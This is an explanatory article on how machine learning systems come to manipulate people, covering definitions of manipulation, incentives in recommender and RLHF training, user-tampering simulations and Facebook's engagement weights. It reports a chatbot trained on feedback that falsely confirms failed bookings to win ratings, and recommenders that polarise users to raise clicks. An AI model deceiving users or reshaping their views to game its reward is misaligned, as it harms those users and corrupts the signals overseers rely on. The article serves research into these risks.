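# Manipulation of people by machine learning systems: incentives from engagement, persuasion and learned approval

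## What counts as manipulation by a machine learning system?

Manipulation by a machine learning system is influence on a person's beliefs, wants or actions that bypasses that person's reasoning or exploits a weakness in it. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether it requires intent, concealment or harm. Much of the concern is about systems that nobody designed to manipulate people. When a developer trains a system to raise a metric that depends on what people do, the system can raise it by changing the people.

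*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a video feed trained to keep people watching might learn to steer a user into a very long series. After enough episodes, the user carries on, still interested or not, because stopping would seem to waste the hours already spent (the sunk cost fallacy). A different kind of case comes from an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). A chatbot tries to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. After training on user feedback, the chatbot would claim that the booking had gone through or try to steer the user away from booking at all. When it claimed success, the user could give a thumbs-up before finding out that there was no ticket.

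The video feed is a case of direct manipulation, which is rewarded because an owner or client gains from the change in the person. Here the platform gains extra hours in which to show advertisements; elsewhere the gain might be a sale or a vote. The booking assistant is a case of second-order manipulation. Nobody benefits when a traveller wrongly believes she has a seat. The false confirmation is rewarded only because it distorts the thumbs-up, which developers treat as a measurement of whether she got what she wanted. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to imagine perfect measurement. If developers could measure exactly how well the assistant had served each user, and trained on that, a false confirmation would not be rewarded. A perfect count of minutes watched would not change the video feed, because the platform wants people to watch for longer.

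In real products, evidence of what users prefer can also be a commercial metric. A thumbs-up is both, since users who seem satisfied tend to keep paying. A chatbot that gets a good rating through flattery can therefore benefit its owner while corrupting its own training signal. Watch time also has both roles, since it earns money and engineers use it as a rough guide to what people like.

### The training behind both cases

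A recommender system is software that chooses which items each user sees. A typical one gathers candidate items and predicts how likely the user is to click on each one, watch it to the end, reply or come back. It combines these predictions into a score for each item and shows the items that score highest. Clicks, replies and the other recorded behaviours are called engagement.

Developers also train some recommenders and most chatbots with reinforcement learning (RL). The system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. Training increases the expected sum of the rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_T, where the number of steps T is called the optimisation horizon. With T = 1, a feed's reward depends only on the next click, but when T covers months, a user who forms a habit also increases the total reward. Carroll and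 colleagues point out that no recommender can make anyone addicted in a single step.

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to continue text. Developers then want it to give answers people approve of, and asking a person to rate every answer would be far too slow. So they train a reward model, which predicts the human verdict. They show people two answers, A and B, record which one each person prefers, and fit a model that gives every answer a score r such that

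P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, people are expected to pick each one half the time; if answer A leads by one point, people are expected to pick it about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The formula uses only which answer the judge picked, not whether the answer was true or served the judge's interests. This makes feedback gaming possible, in which a chatbot earns good ratings by influencing or misleading the judge instead of doing the task better.

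### Incentive, intent, covertness, harm

Carroll and colleagues place the competing notions of manipulation on these four axes. They say that a system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise its reward in training. A developer can look for such an incentive before anyone has been manipulated, by using a causal diagram to check whether some path runs from the system's outputs, through a person's state of mind, to the reward. But a developer cannot tell from the objective alone whether a system will behave manipulatively. A language model trained on novels and internet text can learn to guilt-trip people by imitation, even if no reward ever favoured it, and a system that has an incentive to manipulate may have too little data, training or capacity to find the tactic. Some incentives to influence people are also unobjectionable. Software that orders maths exercises to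 improve a pupil's results has an incentive to change what the pupil believes, and it has to do so to be useful.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which is a weaker claim than saying it has a mind. Without a condition like this, accidents would count as manipulation. For example, a feed early in training chooses videos more or less at random, and it might once show a sequence that is covert, harmful and well rewarded, then never do so again. Calling that manipulation seems too strict.

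On an account by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better by its own model of the world and its own utilities. Nobody can directly observe a chatbot's model of the world or its utilities. A more practical test is to change how the outputs affect people and see whether the system adapts. With the booking assistant, one could let some users see the tool's error messages and train again. If the assistant stopped giving false confirmations to those users but kept giving them to users who couldn't check, chance would be a poor explanation. But there is no agreed threshold for how much adaptation amounts to intent, and some philosophers use a weaker standard for human manipulators. Marcia Baron holds that an aim, plus recklessness about the means, is enough.

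Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It matters because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and few can resist one. Asking people whether they noticed the influence is a weak test, because they may be wrong about how the system works (its engineers may be too) and being asked encourages them to say yes. Researchers can instead measure how well people understand a system, for instance by how well they predict its behaviour. It is harder to decide what exactly must be hidden for an influence to count as covert. Everyone who opens a video app knows that software picks the videos, fewer know that it predicts their watch time, and hardly anyone knows what it has inferred about them. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any one answer fits every context. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) shows how a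 careless answer can cover too much. If it were enough that the reader doesn't know a machine is at work, any undeclared influence from generative AI would be manipulative, including that of an accurate bus timetable with no AI label.

The last criterion is harm, which is why most people care about manipulation. The usual test is whether the person would have been better off, on balance, had the system not acted. If the baseline is the person's earlier state, every change counts as harm, including what a reader learns from the news. Some researchers therefore estimate how people would have shifted "naturally", without the recommender. But that baseline depends on what replaces the recommender, which could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or no platform at all, and some users may naturally drift towards polarisation. Deciding which changes count as harm is a political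 judgement, regardless of the statistics. Manipulation also may not require harm. Organ donor forms that enrol people unless they opt out work partly through inertia, and many regard the result as good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

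### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the most influential account in digital ethics, defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. For example, a banner with a psychiatrist's contact details on a health website is not manipulative, but it becomes manipulative if it is shown only to people whom the advertiser suspects of depression, and only at the hours when they probably feel worst. On this account, manipulation harms people by damaging how they make decisions. Someone who manipulates a man into eating well and exercising for his own good still harms him, because the man no longer knows why he does what he does.

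Much manipulation happens in plain view, which is a problem for the idea that manipulation must be covert. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. A father does not want his daughter to visit New York, so he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. She knows what he is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone. Susser and colleagues reply that such people are usually attempting a covert influence and failing to hide it. That may fit some guilt trips, but it does not fit the nagging teenager, who isn't trying to hide anything and often gets the phone.

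Carroll and colleagues also lean towards requiring covertness, but for a different reason. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But the daughter in Barnhill's example is neither persuaded nor coerced, because she resents the pressure and could still get on the plane.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the target any reason to go along. This definition fits trained systems rather well, because a feed's reward records that the user stayed but not why. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* adds a practical argument against defining manipulation as hidden influence. On that definition, exposing manipulation ends it, so the natural remedy is to teach potential victims to be more alert, even though regulating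 the perpetrator would be more appropriate.

AI researchers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires instead that the influence deliberately circumvent or degrade the target's capacity to reason, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in judgement, often covertly. A definition that doesn't require covertness is better for chatbots, because a chatbot can flatter, plead and nag openly, and these tactics exploit the same weaknesses that hidden influence would. Covertness is still worth measuring, since it makes manipulation harder to resist and detect.

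### Can software manipulate anyone?

One might object that only people manipulate, that software is their tool, and that blaming the software excuses its owner. This objection is right when a campaign instructs a chatbot to frighten voters.

A definition of manipulation that requires human intent works less well where nobody chose the tactic. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a hypothetical engineer at Instagram who trains an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements of interest, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing people extremist videos that urge insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are appalled but cannot look away, and both groups increase viewing time and clicks. The engineer had no idea this would happen. If manipulation requires a human who intends it, none of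 these viewers were manipulated, which is hard to believe of those who kept scrolling against their better judgement.

A definition that drops intention altogether counts too many things as manipulation. The same essay describes Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger who looks like his former drinking partner and feels a strong urge to get drunk. The stranger's face bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. The essay therefore proposes that a feature or behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if that tendency is part of the reason why it is there. This rules out the stranger's face, which would look the same whatever its effect on Daniel, but includes the extremist videos, which are in the feed because of their effect on viewers.

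This fits reinforcement learning well, where a behaviour persists because of its effect on the reward. The fit is less clear for imitation. A language model that copies a guilt trip from a novel does so because the words were in its training data, and whether they ever worked on anyone may not be part of the explanation. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* avoids the question by starting from the manipulated behaviour. It argues that an injustice explains this behaviour and need not involve anyone's intentions, so a mere tool can manipulate.

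Investigators may well find no engineer who intended a system to manipulate people, but its owners are still responsible. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, and the Cardiff University essay concludes that companies have a duty to take precautions before release, whatever their engineers intended.

### A wrong that may fall on no one in particular

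The four axes cover one system and one person at a time. Some political philosophers argue that this misses a deeper, structural wrong. A targeted advertisement may have a very small chance of changing any given viewer's mind. Each viewer then has only a weak complaint, since the attempt will probably fail and a single purchase or vote is a small loss. But if a whole electorate sees the advertisement, a shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide the result. These philosophers call this stochastic manipulation, and they object above all to the power it gives the few people able to direct it.

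Part of their complaint holds even if the attempted influence fails. People stop deliberating in good faith with fellow citizens they believe machines have manipulated, and the companies whose data could show whether that belief is true keep the data private. Feeds tuned for engagement also lead users to human manipulators, whose material tends to be very engaging.

The argument assumes that the effect on each individual is small, which is plausible for advertisements but much less certain for a chatbot that talks with the same person every day for a year. In that case, the individual may also have a serious complaint. Still, a test could find a negligible effect on each of a hundred million users without showing who controls the combined effect.

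### Manipulation and its neighbours

Nudges are the hardest related form of influence to classify. A nudge is a deliberate change in how someone presents a choice, made to alter what people choose while leaving their options open. Susser and colleagues consider nutrition labels harmless but regard placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria as plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified. Defenders of nudges reply that something has to be at eye level. A recommender's designers could make the same argument, since every feed has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that passengers in a crowded subway car inevitably bump into one another, but this does not entitle one of them to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door.

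On most accounts, deception is a narrower category than manipulation. A person can deceive without saying anything false, for example by reciting true reports of recent plane crashes to keep a friend from flying. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one and leaves the victim's reasoning intact.

The table sorts these forms of influence by the four axes, none of which directly measures whether the influence engages a person's reasoning or bypasses it. Carroll and colleagues cover this partly under covertness and partly under harm, which is why nudges and manipulation look so similar in the table.

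| Form of influence | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | Possible; the speaker may gain from agreement | Present, and usually obvious | Low; the target can inspect the reasons | None to the person's reasoning; the advice may still be bad |
| Nudge | Varies; public benefit or private profit | Present; someone arranges the choice | Low for a label, higher for shelf order | Often beneficial in outcome; the cost to autonomy is in dispute |
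| Deception | Usual | Required; the deceiver aims at a belief they think false | High; it fails if the target sees through it | Usual, though some lies are kind |
| Coercion | Usual; the coercer gains from compliance | Required | Low; a threat works only if the target knows of it | Loss of options; the ability to decide survives |
| Manipulation | Usual, but neither necessary nor sufficient | In dispute; for trained systems, an explanation through the effect on people may be enough | Common; in dispute as a requirement | Damage to the process of deciding; the outcome may be good or bad |

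## When does an objective reward changing people instead of serving them?

Suppose a feed shows one item at each step, and its reward is the number of clicks. A balanced item gets a click with probability 0.5, however often the user has seen it. A sensational item gets a click with probability 0.4 for the first three showings, which change the user's taste and raise the probability to 0.9 from then on. Over ten steps, a feed that always shows the balanced item gets an average of 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks, while one that always shows the sensational item gets 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5.

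Which policy earns more depends on the optimisation horizon:

| Horizon (steps) | Clicks from the balanced item | Clicks from the sensational item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Changing the user's taste increases total clicks over four steps but not over three. Each of the first three showings gets 0.1 fewer clicks than the balanced item would, and each later one gets 0.4 more, so a three-step horizon ends before the gain begins. An engineer who lengthened the horizon from three steps to four would make changing people the best policy, even with the same items, users and definition of the reward.

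Many reinforcement learning systems have no fixed last step. Engineers instead multiply a reward k steps in the future by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next click counts. In this example, changing the user yields a higher discounted total reward once γ is above about 0.585.

The arithmetic doesn't show that the user is worse off. Perhaps she would always have loved the sensational item and needed three showings to find out. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who is unsure of her own preferences and learns them from what a provider offers her. Depending on how the provider chooses what she sees, she can discover what she likes, or the provider can manipulate what she believes she likes. Her click rate could rise from 0.4 to 0.9 either way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*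 (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about formal models generally. Telling a different story around the same mathematics can make an influence that had looked sinister look desirable.

### Adding up the clicks of two different people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues trace the problem to adding up rewards over time when each is scored by the person's preferences at that moment. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want them. The first one scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. Over a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories. No policy is best for both the original Bob, who would want the system never to show him such material, and the converted Bob, who would want it always to do so. A recommender that adds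 up clicks as they come in ignores this conflict and counts both Bobs' clicks as if they came from one person with fixed preferences.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't switch back. If the average reward attainable after the switch is higher than the best average without it, then every optimal policy causes the switch when the horizon is long enough. In the feed example, the average is 0.9 after the switch and 0.5 without it.

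A short horizon rules out tactics that need many steps, but it also hides harms that arrive later. Suppose a balanced item earns a click with probability 0.5 each time it is shown. A clickbait headline earns one with probability 0.7, but the disappointed user then clicks on any later item with probability 0.3. Clickbait earns more over one step. Over three steps, opening with clickbait earns 1.3 clicks on average, while showing the balanced item each time earns 1.5. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

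### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines causal influence diagrams, which developers can use to look for such an incentive. Each diagram is a graph whose nodes represent the system's decisions, its rewards (called utilities) and everything else that matters in the situation. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, and an arrow into a decision marks information the system has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

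The recommender's diagram begins with the user's original opinions. An arrow runs from these to the system's model of them, and another runs from the model to the decision, which is the choice of posts. Two arrows leave the posts. One goes directly to clicks, which are the reward. The other goes to the user's influenced opinions, meaning her opinions after reading, and another arrow runs from those to clicks.

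A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its effect on X is a means of getting reward. Everitt and colleagues define this with a counterfactual. Let U be the total reward, and let U(X_d) be the reward if X alone behaved as though the system had made some other decision d, while everything else followed the decision it really made. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

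E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

In the ten-step example, X is the user's taste, and the optimal policy always shows the sensational item, which earns 7.5 clicks. If the user instead had the taste she would have developed from seeing only balanced items, the same showings would earn 0.4 clicks each, or 4.0 in total, so the other 3.5 clicks come from the change in her taste.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram is enough to show where such an incentive is possible, without any numbers. An instrumental control incentive on X is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. In the recommender's diagram, only clicks and influenced opinions lie on such a path. Designers want the system to affect clicks by choosing interesting posts, not by influencing opinions. For instance, a recommender might provoke strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier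 to predict.

If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities are. A path shows only that some probabilities would create an incentive. For example, the balanced and sensational items give the same diagram at three steps as at four, although changing the user increases the total reward only at four. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives, and that drawing the diagram requires knowing the causal relationships first. Carroll and colleagues, in their earlier paper on manipulation, add that the incentive depends on how easily the system can influence people. If its outputs barely affect them, trying to change them may lose more reward than it gains.

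The path does not require a long interaction either. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that people read a post before deciding whether to like it, so a single post can affect the mood in which they judge it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that intention and instrumental control incentives share graphical criteria. A missing path in the diagram therefore rules out that a system intentionally caused an outcome, but the presence of a path does not establish that it did. Penalties on preference shift are one attempt to deal with the path through the user's opinions. Path-specific objectives, which tell a system to ignore that path, are another.

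### How training can hide an incentive and then reveal it

Two systems with the same diagram and the same reward can behave differently if engineers train them with different algorithms. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. It can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. A recommender can cause it by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, or by changing what the remaining users like. Either change makes its predictions more accurate without it learning anything more about the people it was supposed to serve.

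Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A learner may not pursue an incentive that is revealed to it, so good behaviour alone doesn't show that the incentive is hidden. They designed two very simple environments so that a learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive if it were revealed. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on software.

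In the prediction test, a learner guesses two random numbers at every step. Both have a mean of zero, so guessing zero for each gives the lowest expected squared error at that step. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² while a hidden switch is on and is exactly zero while it is off. If the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the switch is off at the next step. That guess adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by σ² one step later. A learner that guesses this way improves its score by making the first number easier to predict.

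The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but having cooperated at the previous step adds one point. Steady cooperation averages 0 per step and steady defection averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so only the present reward counts and the learner should defect. Cooperating would mean giving up reward now for a better position later, as the feed does when it shows the sensational item three times at a loss.

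With ordinary training, the learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed, although the reward was the same. Failures were more common when copying was more frequent, because selection then had more opportunities to act.

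Part of the explanation is that copying rewards foresight that no individual learner has. Copying depends on the final step of an interval, and a learner that cooperated throughout the interval reaches that step in a better position than one that defected, so its behavior spreads. But populations also failed when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploited a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, and so tends to receive the bonus for having done so.

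Each explanation had its own control experiment. When a reinforcement learner that added up rewards over the interval replaced the copying, failures occurred only for intervals longer than one step, as the foresight explanation predicts. The test of the correlation used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action brings, with γ = 0 and no population. The learner came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only from specially prepared starting conditions. This shows that the correlation can be enough on its own, but gives little evidence of how often it would be.

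A platform could unintentionally recreate the population experiment by training each version of a feed on the next click, running several versions for months, and keeping the one with the best retention. Krueger and colleagues didn't study this case, but the selection works on the same principle. Platforms are also deliberately optimising for longer-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that looks for behaviour within a session that predicts whether users will return, and rewards recommendations for the engagement that follows them. Long-running online A/B tests found higher engagement and retention. The developers say they worry that chasing immediate engagement could hurt users in the long term, which is the clickbait problem. But higher retention doesn't show whether the feed served users better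 or changed them.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If one learner gives up reward to improve its copy, another gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced bad behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although populations of ten learners with one-step intervals still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

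It didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would choose. Showing a user type an article always raised its interest in that kind of article, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, using 20 learners and selecting for accuracy every ten steps.

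Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the service. Accuracy alone might explain the extra change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. This suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit the incentive that population-based training revealed.

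Context swapping made no significant difference to the change in users under population-based training, and it hampered learning under ordinary training. The method relies on the copies staying alike, but in the news simulation each group of users changed in its own way, so behaviour that suited one copy could be wrong for the next. Real audiences in different countries or age groups would probably cause the same difficulty.

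### A recommender that polarises its users

In the news simulation, the recommender only predicted clicks, and the selection process favoured longer-term results. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a recommender designed to take later rewards into account. They add a hidden variable to the diagram for the opinions that a user's recorded behaviour doesn't capture. Two students, Alice and Bob, might click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The articles the recommender shows can also change these hidden opinions and so affect its later reward.

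User tampering is learnable if influencing users' hidden opinions would raise the expected reward. A recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish this from reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that scores it. In user tampering, the function still counts clicks correctly, but the user has changed. Several remedies for reward tampering therefore don't carry over, because they require that a person's hidden preferences not affect what the system observes next, and a recommender needs that effect in order to learn.

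In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender trained by Q-learning with γ = 0.999 chose an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source at each of 30 steps. A "strong left" user began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. A "moderate left" user began at 0.3 for left-wing, 0.25 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirrored them, and a centrist clicked on centrist articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.2. Each time a partisan user saw an article from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on their own side's articles was multiplied by a random factor averaging more than 1, up to a ceiling of 0.75. This rule is much simplified from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

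With left-wing users, the trained recommender showed left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which let it infer what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on but which made them more partisan. For the remaining half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. With right-wing users, the pattern was reversed. For the strong left user, showing a right-wing article lost 0.3 of a click, but once partisanship reached its maximum, each left-wing article brought 0.35 more clicks than it would have at the start, so the gain in the second half could easily exceed the loss in the second quarter.

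The centrist was an exception. The polarising rule didn't apply to this user, and the recommender showed what the user already liked. The same algorithm with the same reward tampered with users only where tampering worked, which is hard to attribute to chance. The recommender also went through the same three phases with partisan users it had not encountered in training.

A crude policy that wasn't designed to tamper earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first ten steps and then always chose the source with the most clicks per recommendation so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly settled on the tampering policy anyway. The similar rewards also suggest that the incentive to tamper was weak in this simulation, and that a modest penalty might have outweighed it. But the comparison is imperfect because random recommendations polarise some users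 by accident.

### From toy users towards real ones

In both simulations, people's tastes change because the researchers wrote a rule that changes them. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the shift in their news simulation is built in, and say they were testing whether the training method increases it. The results also depend on the rule. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, articles from the opposing side make users more extreme. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), people's opinions drift to the extremes because the recommender shows them more of what they already favour. An optimiser could exploit either effect, but a safeguard built for one would fail against the other. For example, showing people more opposing views would make matters worse in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

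Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment was far simpler than an industrial platform. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges towards the best policy. The deep versions that platforms use have no such guarantee and might settle on a harmless policy even where tampering would earn more reward. The simulation therefore shows that a learner can find the tactic when it exists, but not how often it exists on real platforms.

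Later theoretical work varies both the recommender's objective and how users behave. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) give the recommender an objective that rewards engagement and penalises polarisation and large departures from how opinions would have developed without it. With suitable weights the system is stable, but if engagement is weighted too heavily, the interaction between recommender and users can become unstable. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) drops the assumption that people click on whatever they see. A user who always clicks drifts away from her initial opinion, while one who gradually uses the service less drifts back but eventually stops using it. A more flexible strategy lets her keep clicking at a moderate rate and limit the drift. Users who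 care much more about content than about drift do no better than those who always click.

Other researchers have replaced the hand-written rule with language models that play the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender offered 50 such agents only action and horror films. The agents rated 500 randomly chosen films after scrolling through 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. Their ratings for the two genres tended to rise, particularly after more than 20 pages, and very different genres generally got lower ratings. No one had programmed this change, which makes it better evidence than a fixed rule. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, so the agents may have been reproducing a familiar pattern, and the researchers ask for validation on other data. The recommender was also fixed in advance, so the experiment tested whether exposure changes taste,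 not whether a recommender would learn to use that effect. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) stays closer to real people by starting each simulated user from a real person's history and letting a second profile change with each round of recommendations.

On real platforms, the recommender changes along with its users, a difficulty that simulations avoid. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this largely to the recommender, which had learned from people's responses during the campaign and reallocated their feeds between categories of content, rather than to a change in what people wanted. Clicks alone could not separate these explanations,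 so the researchers also examined how the feeds had changed and which users had responded.

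## Has engagement ranking on social platforms manipulated its users?

Researchers have looked hardest for manipulation of real people, rather than simulated ones, on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter (renamed X in July 2023). A feed can change what its users want or believe, or it can only exploit an impulse they already have, such as the urge to answer an insult. Either can happen without an algorithm that has learned to manipulate, because engineers decide much of what a feed rewards.

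### How Facebook scored a post

Large platforms commonly combine a recommender's predictions into a weighted sum. If P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that user u responds to post i with action a, such as a like or a comment, and w_a is the weight of that action, the post's score is

score(u, i) = Σ_a w_a × P(a | u, i)

Machine learning supplies the probabilities, but people at the company choose the weights.

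In late 2017, Facebook users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before, according to internal documents reviewed by Metz of CNN Business. That December the company planned a new ranking metric called "meaningful social interactions", which it launched in early 2018. The metric gave points to each kind of interaction and took account of the relationship between the people involved. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, a like earned 1 point and, as of January 2018, a reshare earned 5 and a text comment 15 to 30. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), published in the Washington Post, reported that from 2017 Facebook counted each of its five reaction emojis ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes.

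An invented example shows how such weights affect ranking. Suppose a like counts for 1 point, a reaction emoji for 5 and a comment for 15. A user would like a friend's holiday photo with probability 0.20 and comment on it with probability 0.01, so the photo scores 0.20 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.35. She would like a post attacking her views on abortion with probability 0.05, give it an angry face with probability 0.04 and comment on it with probability 0.03. The post scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.70 and ranks above the photo. By September 2020 Facebook had cut the weight of a reaction emoji to between 0 and 2 points. But even if the angry face counted for nothing, the post would score 0.50 and still rank above the photo, because people also comment when they are angry.

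Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Post for dwelling on anger when the extra weight applied to all five emojis. The criticism is fair, and it bears on intent. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook said it gave emojis more weight because choosing one took an extra step and so indicated a stronger emotional impression than a like did. The formula could therefore favour posts that made people angry even if nobody at Facebook wanted angry users.

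However, one Facebook employee warned early on that the weights could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and let in more spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In 2019 an internal report found that the 2018 change had boosted articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. A company spokesman later said that Facebook had tested several versions of the metric before launch and done significant research. By Marcia Baron's standard of recklessness, Facebook's conduct in the years after those warnings looks worse than its conduct at the launch.

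The change also affected the people who write posts. In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that the post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's pieces on self-care and animals struggled to get attention. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India told Facebook's researchers the change had forced them to be more negative to get engagement. These complaints come from organizations with a stake in the ranking, and they don't measure what happened to readers. But if the complaints are right, the ranking changed what people posted, and therefore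 what everyone on Facebook could see, including anyone who had found a way to avoid the ranking.

### When a longer session is worth less to the user

A platform can mistake extra comments for a sign that people are getting what they want, even when it cares only about its users' welfare. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can happen. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

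The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, an item tempts the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay, and it also decides whether to open the app. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self while it is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. Viewing any item also means giving up W, the value of whatever the user would have done instead.

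A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. The expected length of the session, E[T], and its expected net value to the reflective self, E[S], are

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

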